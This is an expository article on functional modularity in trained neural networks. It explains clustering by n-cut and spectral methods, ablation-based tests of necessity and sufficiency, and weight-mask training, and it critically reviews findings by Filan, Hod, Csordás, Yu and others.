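# Functional modularity in trained neural networks: finding modules and establishing what they do

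## What counts as a module in a trained network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer usually takes its input from the layer before. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Engineers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody chooses what job each neuron or weight will do.

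A module in a trained network is a part proposed as the unit that performs one function. The part may be a group of neurons or a set of weights, and the function may be as narrow as adding two numbers or as broad as handling grammar. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, list some expected benefits of modular networks: their parts could combine in new ways, people could interpret them more easily, and learning a new task would be less likely to harm performance on an old one. Whether ordinary training produces modules is an empirical question, but answering it requires first deciding what a researcher must show before saying that a part performs a function. This issue arises with every method of looking for modules.

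Many of the methods remove part of the network. A subnetwork is what remains when a researcher keeps some of the weights and sets the rest to zero. A weight mask marks each weight with a one if it stays and a zero if it is removed. Swapping the zeros and ones gives the inverted mask, which removes the subnetwork and keeps everything else. Engineers also remove weights to make networks smaller, which is called pruning, whereas researchers use ablation to silence a part and see what the network can no longer do.

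The related term "circuit" comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components, or the features they represent, and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit describes how the network produces a behaviour. Calling part of a network a module claims less about how that part works and more about its boundary, namely that this part does the job and the rest of the network does not. Usage is inconsistent, however, since *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes circuit analysis as a search for minimal subnetworks responsible for particular behaviours, which is close to a search for modules.

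### Simon's rooms and Fodor's modules

The idea of a module predates trained neural networks. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a hypothetical building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature initially varies widely from cubicle to cubicle, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ from one another. After a few days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

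Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. He proposed that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building's temperature over time. He also expressed the condition mathematically, as a table of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles. When cubicles from the same room are listed next to each other, the large numbers all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, with only zeros and small numbers outside them. If neurons replace cubicles and weights replace heat flows, the table describes a network with densely connected groups and weak links between them.

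Simon noted that near-decomposability makes a system easy to describe, and warned that complex systems without it may largely escape our observation and understanding. Investigators may therefore find modules partly because other kinds of organization are harder for them to detect.

The word "module" is common in the study of mind in large part because of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules were psychological systems, such as those behind perception and language. Roughly, a modular system deals with one kind of subject matter, is innate, has its own dedicated neural hardware, shares no general resources such as memory or attention with other systems, and is not built from simpler processes. Fodor thought perhaps the most important feature was informational encapsulation, which means that a system cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. The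 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge. Fodor allowed for degrees of modularity, and by "modular" he meant modular "to some interesting extent".

Later writers dropped some of Fodor's criteria. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines modules by functional specialization and doesn't require automatic operation or encapsulation. Research on trained networks mostly uses this looser definition. Innateness doesn't obviously apply to a network that starts from random weights. Encapsulation is rarely required either, so a group of neurons can take input from the whole rest of the network and still count as a module, provided that a distinct function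 depends on it. Finding that a network is modular in this sense therefore doesn't support the idea that it contains encapsulated faculties of the kind Fodor described.

### Wiring, response and function

The term "modularity" refers to two properties. Structural modularity means that neurons are strongly connected within groups and weakly connected between them, which researchers can judge from the connections alone. Functional modularity means that different functions depend on different parts of the network, which researchers test by keeping or removing parts and observing the effects.

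In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether structural modularity guarantees functional specialization. They built a small network with two groups of 25 neurons. Each group was fully connected internally, but only a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the groups were present. Each group received its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the task, a group had to recognize its own digit and, ideally, receive one more bit from the other group, indicating whether the two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even).

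They measured structure by a standard score, Q, which compares the share of connections that lie inside groups with the share to expect from chance. For this network the share inside is 1/(1 + *p*) and chance gives one half, so

Q = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*).

Q is zero when the groups connect to each other as densely as they do internally, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they do not connect at all. A value of 0.4 corresponds to about one in nine of the possible cross-connections, which is already very modular by the usual standards. At that level, the two groups showed only weak specialization on three measures: how well a separately trained decoder could identify each digit from each group's activations, the effect of silencing a group, and how activations compared across inputs. Specialization rose sharply only as Q came close to its maximum. Because this is a toy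 network, the experiment does not show how often structural and functional modularity differ in large networks, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that structural modularity guarantees functional specialization.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, where functions are separate but the wiring diagram looks shared. Csordás and colleagues point out that neurons can act as mere "wires" while the weights do the computing. Their example is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a state along. Some of its neurons serve as gates, and either the current input or the stored state can control a gate, each through its own weights. Someone who sorts neurons into groups would therefore see one shared gate and miss the two separate mechanisms in the weights that control it.

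Selectivity is a third property, and it is easy to mistake for function. A neuron is selective if it responds more to one kind of input, or during one task, than to others. Béna and Goodman borrow an analogy from Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, that watching a car's speedometer reveals the speed but very little about what moves the car. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe a case where selectivity was misleading. They trained a recurrent network on 11 cognitive tasks and chose two that share no computation. Judged by the variance of their activations, 30% of the neurons counted as specialized for one of the two tasks. But when they assigned neurons to tasks on this basis and ablated each set, the collateral damage outweighed the selective effect, and the network scored zero on their index of separation.

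*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives three requirements for a mechanistic explanation. The explanation must identify particular components or features, these must fit together into a circuit, and editing them must change behaviour in the way the explanation predicts. A list of selective neurons meets the first requirement but doesn't establish whether the neurons form a circuit or whether editing them would change behaviour as predicted.

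### Keeping a part and removing it

In a hypothetical example of these tests, a network performs two tasks, A and B, each with ten possible answers, so guessing scores about 10% on either task. A researcher who suspects that a part M performs task A runs the whole network, then M alone, then everything except M.

| What remains | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 98% | 97% |
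| Only M | 95% | 10% |
| Everything except M | 12% | 96% |

A part of a network is sufficient for a function if it can perform the function alone. M alone scores 95% on A but is useless for B, so it is sufficient for A but not for B. A part is necessary for a function if the network cannot perform the function without it. Removing M lowers the score on A to about chance and barely changes the score on B, so M is necessary for A but not for B.

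In a double dissociation, removing one part of the network harms task A but spares task B, and removing another part does the reverse. The table already contains one if the second part is the rest of the network, because keeping only M means removing everything else. Researchers usually want a smaller second part, say a part N whose removal leaves A at 97% and reduces B to 11%. The second removal matters because A might just be the more fragile task. In that case, any damage of that size might ruin A first, and the effect of removing M would not be evidence of anything special about M. A's fragility cannot explain why removing N spares A and ruins B. Saha and colleagues describe double dissociation as neuroscience's gold standard for modularity, although it has its critics.

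Suppose now that training has left the network with two copies of the machinery for A, one inside M and one outside.

| What remains | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 98% | 97% |
| Only M | 95% | 10% |
| Everything except M | 98% | 96% |

M is still sufficient for A but no longer necessary, because the other copy can perform A when M is removed. A researcher who only removes parts would conclude that M has nothing to do with A, and one who only isolates parts would conclude that M is where A happens, but neither test justifies its conclusion. Both copies may contribute in the intact network, or one may be idle, and these two tests cannot establish which is true. Removing each copy separately and then both together would at least reveal the redundancy.

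Parts that are necessary for a task but not sufficient for it are more common than the reverse. A network needs its first layer for every task, but that layer can't perform any task alone, so nobody would say that it performs task A. Shared stages like this also make tests of the parts around them harder to interpret. If A and B both rely on some weights that process the input, then a subnetwork that can do A must include those weights, and removing it will also damage B, however separate the two computations are after that stage. Csordás and colleagues accordingly note that inverting a mask works only for functions whose weights are entirely disjoint.

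Current claims of modularity often rest on only some of these tests. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated which neurons mattered most and took the top 0.1%. They then replaced those neurons' activations with activations from an altered version of the problem, and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Across six models, accuracy fell on average by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. The pattern held for each of the four domains, as in a double dissociation, which is good evidence that the domains depend on different neurons. Because the test disrupts neurons but never isolates them, it provides evidence about whether a domain's neurons are necessary,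 but not about whether they are sufficient. The modules also lack sharp boundaries. Two tasks from the same domain shared on average only 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

### Specialization, reuse and composition

Csordás and colleagues found something like the hypothetical network with two copies of one mechanism. They trained networks to compute two separate sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, and the networks learned addition twice, using largely different weights for each sum.

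Csordás and colleagues separate two properties that a modular network might have: specialization, where different functions use different parts, and reuse, where the same part performs a function wherever it is needed. They distinguish both from composition, where the output of one part becomes the input of another. For example, a network could compute (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) with two adders that feed one multiplier. This network has specialization, because adding and multiplying use different weights, and it has composition, but it lacks reuse because each sum has its own adder. A network that computes both sums with a single adder and outputs them separately has reuse without composition. A network that uses the same weights for every addition and multiplication has reuse without specialization.

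The typical networks that Csordás and colleagues tested tended to specialize without reuse. A multiplier that serves both *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e* is trained on both expressions, and therefore on a wider range of numbers, so it should handle values of *a* and *b* that were missing from the training examples for the first. Two separate multipliers each learn from less data. Duplication also makes networks harder to edit, because someone who overlooks the second copy of a function will change it in one place and leave it unchanged in the other.

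### Neurons, weights or directions

All of these tests require a choice of unit. Superposition is the main reason to doubt that the obvious candidate, the single neuron, is the right one. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, where a feature is something the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel in an image. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of their joint activations, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Interference stays low as long as the features seldom occur together. Silencing either neuron damages more than one feature, so even a single-neuron ablation does not isolate a feature.

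A network can be functionally modular even when its functions share neurons. For example, one function might depend on a signal *a* and another on a signal *b*, while one neuron carries *a* + *b* and a second carries *a* − *b*. Both neurons respond to both signals, and silencing either one harms both functions. But the sum of the two activations depends only on *a*, and their difference only on *b*. Removing the sum while leaving the difference untouched therefore disables the first function and spares the second. The modules here are subspaces, sets of directions in a layer's activations that need not line up with single neurons.

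Saha and colleagues use this kind of case to distinguish superposition, which concerns how features share neurons, from functional modularity, which concerns whether one computation can fail while another continues. A network can be functionally modular even if it spreads every signal across every neuron, but this is not guaranteed, because a spread-out representation may not contain separable subspaces. If a search finds no modules among the neurons, there may still be some among the weights or the directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to decompose a network into interpretable parts as an open question.

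## Finding modules by clustering neurons

Researchers can look for modules without a hypothesis about what a network's parts do. They use clustering methods to sort neurons into groups by their weights or activations, then study what each group does later. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used only the weights, so they could analyze a network without running it on any images. They measured clusterability, the degree of structural modularity in a network.

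### From weights to groups

Filan and colleagues first turned the network into a graph of nodes joined by edges. Each neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs, is a node, and an edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers if the weight between them isn't zero. The edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight, so a connection that excites the next neuron counts the same as an equally strong one that inhibits it. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node stands for the whole output of one filter.

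A neuron's degree is the total strength of the edges that touch it. To score a division of the graph into groups, Filan and colleagues used the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of the edges leaving the group) / (total degree of the group's neurons).

A lower n-cut means a cleaner division. For example, suppose four neurons form a chain with edges a–b = 1, b–c = 0.2 and c–d = 1. Neurons a and d have degree 1, and b and c have degree 1.2. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, each has a total degree of 2.2 and an outgoing strength of 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2, or about 0.18. If the groups are {a} and {b, c, d}, the edge between them has strength 1, so the n-cut is 1/1 + 1/3.4, or about 1.29. Dividing by the degree discourages splitting off single neurons, because a group of one neuron has no internal edges and so always contributes the maximum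 of 1.

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's connection strength that goes to neurons outside it. That share is 9% for the good split in the example and 65% for the bad one.

A real network has too many possible divisions to check, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering. It combines a matrix *A* of edge strengths and a diagonal matrix *D* of the neurons' degrees into the normalized Laplacian, *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*). Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns one number to every neuron, and the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues assign similar numbers to strongly connected neurons. In the chain, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives all four neurons the same number. The next eigenvalue is 1/6, and its eigenvector gives a, b, c and d the numbers 1, 0.83, −0.83 and −1, which separates a and b from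 c and d. To find *k* groups, the method uses the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the neurons, then groups neurons that lie close together. Filan and colleagues set *k* to 12.

Clustering will find a fairly good division in any network with a few large weights and many small ones, even if training did not organize it. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated this 50 times. Shuffling keeps the sizes of a layer's weights but destroys their arrangement. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the arrangement of its weights must be the reason.

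### How clusterable trained networks are

The main experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Filan and colleagues trained them on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), then pruned 90% of the weights during further training. They pruned because pressure to minimize connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biological systems. They also trained some networks with dropout, which silences random neurons at each training step. Each row of the table shows results for five pruned networks.

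| Network and task | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled versions | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, two half-digits of the same class | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Fully connected, sum of two half-digits | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
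| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks are slightly but consistently more clusterable than chance. With 12 groups, an n-cut of 8.88 means that on average 74% of a group's connection strength goes to neurons outside it, compared with 77% after shuffling. Dropout lowers this share from 74% to 70%. Simon's comparison to rooms with well-insulated walls fits such networks poorly. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

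The arrangement seems to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained 20 networks on randomly labeled random images, too many for the networks to memorize, and no network beat all of its shuffled versions. When they cut the set to 3,000 images, few enough to memorize, each of the ten networks trained without dropout beat all of its shuffled versions.

The "halves" datasets were designed to test the hypothesis that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. Each image shows two digits side by side, each squeezed to half its width. In one version, the digits belong to the same class, and the network has to identify it. In the other, the digits are unrelated, and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum. A network could solve the sum task by processing each half separately and combining the results late, so clusters should be clearer on that task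 if the hypothesis is right. For pruned networks, the gap between the trained and shuffled n-cuts was 0.72 on the sum task and 0.11 on the same-class task. With clothing in place of digits, the two gaps were much closer to each other, at 0.41 and 0.35.

Filan and colleagues also tested a similar idea by mixing MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. They expected different regions of the network to specialize in different kinds of image, giving a lower n-cut than training on either dataset alone, but the n-cut fell between the two. Digits and lines never appear together, whereas a network must handle both halves of a split image at once. Perhaps that encourages separate processing of the halves, though these experiments don't test this explanation.

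Results for larger convolutional networks were mostly negative. Filan and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16, an image classifier, on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, under ten combinations of pruning and other training techniques. Two combinations gave consistently positive results, and both included pruning and dropout. Under the other eight, only one network in 40 beat all of its shuffled versions.

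Many of the shuffled VGG networks had extremely low n-cuts, such as the 3.60 in the table. Shuffling destroys any arrangement produced by training, so a low n-cut is not always a sign of organization. Filan and colleagues also saw near-zero scores in some of their fully connected networks, which they traced to small groups of neurons that were effectively disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks until the score was clearly above zero. If shuffling also tends to create disconnected groups, some of the VGG comparisons may be poor evidence of how training organized the network.

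They also analyzed six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions. The differences were statistically clear but small, with the trained n-cuts between 1% and 7% below the shuffled averages. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with a shuffled average of 4.185 and a standard deviation of only 0.001.

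### Training for clusterability, and a flaw in the measure

To make networks more clusterable, Filan and colleagues added a regularizer, a training penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. These eigenvalues are small when the graph divides easily. In small pruned networks, the penalty reduced the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and raised the share of networks that were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions from four in ten to seven in ten. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalized networks were less clusterable on average than their own shuffled versions. Golechha and colleagues later found that the clusters in pre-trained models were interconnected, and then trained networks with their own clusterability loss.

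The other method changed only the starting weights. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened those between neurons with different tags. The fully connected networks then trained as usual and lost no accuracy, and on MNIST their n-cut after pruning was 5.75 instead of 8.88. The method had little effect on convolutional networks. The tags had nothing to do with the task, so strong clusters in a trained network may reflect its starting weights as well as what it learned.

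A deeper problem with judging modularity from the weights is that very different weights can compute the same function. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs a neuron's summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output exactly the same. If neuron b in the chain above is a ReLU neuron that receives input from a and feeds c, this change raises the a–b edge to 10 and lowers the b–c edge to 0.02. The n-cut of the split {a, b}, {c, d} then drops from 0.18 to about 0.01. Filan and colleagues recognized that their regularizer would encourage this kind of rescaling, which wouldn't make a network more modular "in any real sense". They therefore rescaled every hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed size after each training step that used the regularizer.

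### Whether the clusters do anything

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* includes a first attempt to test what clusters contribute. The experimenters divided a network trained on Fashion-MNIST into ten clusters, then silenced each cluster's neurons in a single layer. They counted such a group of neurons as important if it made up at least 5% of the layer, silencing it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and the reduction was larger than for any of 100 random groups of the same size from that layer. Several groups met all three criteria.

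They also silenced pairs of important pieces. When silencing one piece did no significant extra harm once the other was silenced, they inferred that information flows between the two. But the same result could occur without any information passing between them. If one piece detects sleeves, another detects collars, and the network needs both to recognize a shirt, silencing either piece ruins the classification, so silencing the second does no further harm. They warn that the paper provides "almost no understanding of the specific function" of its modules.

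Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) developed these tests further in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided each small or medium network into 16 clusters and each ImageNet network into 32, then split each cluster by layer because early and late layers represent different things. They compared each piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

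They measured two properties of each group, importance and coherence. Importance is the loss of accuracy when they remove all the weights into and out of the group. Coherence is how much the group's neurons respond to the same features. To estimate coherence, they optimized an image to excite the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite every neuron in the group, the neurons probably detect related features. They also tested coherence with respect to classes, by checking whether removing a group reduced accuracy on some classes much more than on others.

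Two statistics summarize the results for a network. The Fisher statistic depends only on ranks. Each cluster gets a number *p* according to its rank among the 20 groups, from 0.025 if it scores higher than all 19 random groups to 0.975 if it scores lower than all of them. For *n* clusters,

Fisher statistic = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

If the clusters were no different from random groups, the expected value would be 0.98. The effect measure, which depends on the size of the differences, is the average of 2*x*/(*x* + *μ*), where *x* is a cluster's score and *μ* is the mean score of its random groups. It equals 1 if every cluster's score equals its *μ*.

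These two statistics can disagree. Suppose a network has ten clusters. Removing any one of four of them does twice as much damage as removing an average random group, and more than removing any of the 19 random groups. Removing any one of the other six does only a tenth of the average damage, and less than removing any of the 19. The logarithm gives the top rank a value of 3.69 and the bottom rank only 0.025, so the Fisher statistic is about 1.49, well above the 0.98 expected by chance. The effect measure is only 0.64 because most of the clusters hardly matter. The network has more highly important clusters than chance would produce, even though its average cluster is less important than a random group.

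The table below gives part of the results, for clusters that Hod and colleagues found by analyzing each network as a whole. "Activations" marks clusters based on correlations between neurons' activations. A blank means they report no result for that combination.

| Network | Basis for clusters | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Feature coherence: Fisher | Feature coherence: effect | Class coherence: Fisher |
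|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| | Activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| | Activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 | 2.12 |
| | Activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
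| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| | Activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | | | 1.91 | 1.06 | |
| | Activations | | | 1.87 | 1.05 | |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | | | 1.13 |
| | Activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | | | 0.92 |

Every Fisher statistic for importance is above 0.98, but six of the ten effect measures are below 1. The VGG network on CIFAR-10, with clusters based on weights, closely resembles the hypothetical network. The effect measure somewhat exaggerates the contrast because its value for any one cluster cannot exceed 2. Very damaging removals therefore count for less than they would in a simple average, and a value below 1 doesn't prove that the average damage was lower.

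The neurons in a cluster generally shared visual features but not classes, so a typical cluster is unlikely to be a "dog module" or a "truck module". Hod and colleagues also found that, in the first layer of networks trained to add two half-digits, almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image. This fits the idea that clusters come from separate processing, but it is evidence about what the neurons respond to, so the caution about selectivity applies.

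Redundancy could explain some of these results. If several neurons carry nearly the same signal, clustering will tend to group them together. Removing that group eliminates every copy of the signal, whereas removing a random group usually leaves some copies in place. The cluster would then look both important and coherent, even if it were just one feature repeated several times. Dropout and a penalty on large weights should both encourage redundancy, so Hod and colleagues trained VGG networks without either. For three of the four ways of forming clusters, the Fisher statistic for importance remained well above 0.98, so redundancy is probably not the whole explanation. The coherence figures they print for these networks repeat the removal-test figures row by row, presumably by mistake, so we can't tell from them whether redundancy explains the coherence results.

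Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way to screen a network for groups of neurons that deserve closer study. The tests don't identify which subtask a group performs. They also can't provide a double dissociation, because they measure damage to performance on a single overall task.

### Clustering by activity

Neurons can also be grouped by their activations. For the activation-based clusters in the table, Hod and colleagues ran the network on a set of images and linked two neurons more strongly the more their activations were correlated, positively or negatively. This method can link neurons in distant layers, which have no direct connection. It also requires data, so the clusters depend on which images the researcher chooses. Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between clustering by activations and clustering by weights, though they had reason to expect the extra information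 to produce better clusters.

Neurons with similar activations can affect the output differently. Two neurons might both detect a vertical stroke, while one contributes to the answer "1" and the other to "4". In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared "upstream" measures of similarity, based on how neurons respond to inputs, with "downstream" measures, based on how changes in neurons affect the output or the error. In small fully connected networks, measures of the same type usually produced similar groupings of neurons, but upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. Dropout greatly increased modularity in their experiments.

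This disagreement matters for anyone who wants to infer functions from clusters. If a module is a part of the network that a function depends on, then downstream similarity is closer to the right criterion, and clusters based on activations alone may divide the network in the wrong places. Even the downstream measures are indirect, because they use derivatives, which describe the effect of a tiny change in a neuron's activation and may not predict the effect of silencing it.

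The same issue affects a recent attempt to cluster neurons in language models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, studied three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They recorded each neuron's average activation on each of many text samples. They then divided the neurons and texts together into *K* modules, each consisting of a set of neurons and a set of texts. Their algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever module most improves a score, and stops when no move helps. The score is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module, multiplied by a term that penalizes very small modules.

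Yu and colleagues tested whether the modules carry information about content by training a simple classifier to predict a text's category from *K* numbers, the average activation of each module. In the largest model, with 15 modules, the classifier was correct for 82.4% of new texts, compared with 79.1% for the best of five standard clustering methods. They also had language models summarize the texts that activated each module most, and used the summaries to name the modules. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for algorithmic programming at *K* = 10 split at *K* = 20 into more specialized ones, including one for analyzing and debugging code.

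This is good evidence that groups of neurons are more active on some subjects than on others, but much weaker evidence for "decoupled" modules. The algorithm assigns each neuron to exactly one module, so the lack of overlap is an assumption of the method. It also searches for modules whose neurons are most active on their own texts, so we should expect to find that pattern afterwards. The main experiments never remove a module to see which abilities get worse. Han and colleagues did disrupt neurons in language models, but they chose the neurons by a different procedure, so their results can't validate these modules.

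### The objection that neurons are only wires

Csordás and colleagues observe that neurons can be mere "wires". This is also an objection to clustering neurons, whether by weights or by activations, because two functions can share a neuron while using entirely different weights.

In a minimal example, a neuron *h* receives input from *x*₁ during task A and from *x*₂ during task B. It sends its output to both *y*₁, which gives the answer to A, and *y*₂, which gives the answer to B. Each task uses one weight into *h* and one out of it, and the tasks share no weights. Removing the two weights for A leaves B intact, so the network is functionally modular at the level of weights. But removing *h* destroys both tasks. If all four weights are 1, splitting the neurons by task gives an n-cut of 1.33, whichever side *h* is on. The lowest possible n-cut, 1.14, comes from cutting off a single outer neuron,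 a split that gives no information about the tasks.

Filan and colleagues built their graph from the network's weights, but their clustering still requires every neuron to belong entirely to one group. This limitation matters most for negative results. If a network such as VGG on CIFAR-10 doesn't divide into clear clusters, its functions may still depend on separate weights.

However, a single neuron can carry signals for two functions only if the signals don't arrive together. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are active at the same time, *h* carries their sum, and *y*₁ receives a signal contaminated by the other task. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their experiments with two separate additions. A feedforward network, in which information passes through the layers only once, can't use the same parts for both sums at the same moment, so they gave the network one pair of numbers at a time.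 Interference is also a problem for the two half-digits, which enter the network together. Several neurons together can keep simultaneous signals apart, as in the earlier example with *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.

This objection is weaker against positive results from removing neurons. If silencing a cluster ruins one function and spares another, the first function needs those neurons, though they may only carry information computed elsewhere. If removing a cluster harms two functions, the cluster may still contain separate machinery for each, which only a test on individual weights could reveal.

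## Learning a weight mask for a chosen function

Csordás and colleagues started with a function and searched for the weights that perform it, whereas clustering starts with the network and leaves function for later. They trained a weight mask on a network that had already learned its task.

### How mask training works

The researcher trains a network, freezes its weights, and chooses a target task, normally part of what the network can already do. For a network that adds and multiplies, the target task might be addition alone. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trained the weights, then adjusts only the mask, to remove as many weights as possible while keeping performance on the target task high.

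Each weight *w* has its own adjustable number, a logit *l*, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

σ(*l*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*)).

Csordás and colleagues started every logit at a value that gives a probability of 0.9, which is about 2.2. At each training step, they drew a random mask from these probabilities with a formula called the Gumbel-sigmoid:

*s* = σ((*l* − log(log *U*₁ / log *U*₂)) / *τ*).

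Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn anew at each step, and *τ* is a positive constant called the temperature. The weight stays in the network for that step if *s* is above 0.5. With *l* = 2.2, the draws *U*₁ = 0.5 and *U*₂ = 0.9 give *s* = 0.58, so the weight stays. If *U*₁ were 0.2 instead, *s* would be 0.37 and the weight would drop out.

The formula keeps each weight with probability exactly σ(*l*). Rearranging the condition *s* > 0.5 gives *U*₁ > *U*₂^(e^*l*). For a given *U*₂, this happens with probability 1 − *U*₂^(e^*l*), and averaging over *U*₂ gives 1 − 1/(e^*l* + 1), which equals σ(*l*). The temperature cancels out, so Csordás and colleagues set it to 1.

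Rounding *s* to 0 or 1 creates a problem for gradient descent, which needs to know how a small change in *l* would affect the error. A small change in *l* usually leaves the rounded value where it was, so the slope is zero. The straight-through estimator gets around this by defining the mask value as

*b* = [1(*s* > 0.5) − *s*]_stop + *s*,

where 1(*s* > 0.5) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and "stop" tells the training algorithm to treat the bracket as a constant. When the network runs, the two copies of *s* cancel and *b* is exactly 0 or 1. When the algorithm works out how to change *l*, the bracket contributes nothing, so it uses the slope of *s*.

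The network then runs with *w* × *b* in place of each weight *w*. To remove weights that the target task doesn't need, Csordás and colleagues added a penalty to the error:

penalty = *α* × (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*_N),

where *N* is the number of weights and *α* sets the strength. This pushes every logit down with the same constant force. A logit stays high only if keeping its weight reduces the error on the target task enough to resist the push. To get a steadier estimate of that benefit, they tried four to eight random masks at each step, each on a different part of the training batch.

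After training, the mask is no longer drawn at random. It keeps each weight whose probability is above 0.5 and removes the rest. Most probabilities finish close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold matters little.

The mask has to be binary because a mask with intermediate values could rewrite the function. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, *x*₁ + *x*₂, with both weights equal to 1. A mask with the values 1 and 0.5 turns this into *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, which the network never computed. A binary mask can only keep or delete each term. Deletion can also change what a network computes, but it gives mask training much less freedom.

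### Setting the penalty

If the penalty strength *α* is too low, separate functions appear to share weights. In a network of 1,000 weights, for example, addition might need 100 weights and multiplication a different 100. If the penalty is so weak that both masks also keep the same 500 useless weights, each mask has 600 weights, 500 of which appear in both. A researcher would conclude that the two functions share most of their weights when they share none. If *α* is too high, the masks lose weights that the target tasks need, and the researcher compares incomplete sets of weights.

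Csordás and colleagues chose *α* by training a mask on the network's full task, where a good mask should barely reduce accuracy. They raised *α* until performance started to drop, then lowered it until the masked network recovered enough of the original performance, such as 95%. They found that the results were not very sensitive to the exact value and that a value chosen for one network size worked well for others.

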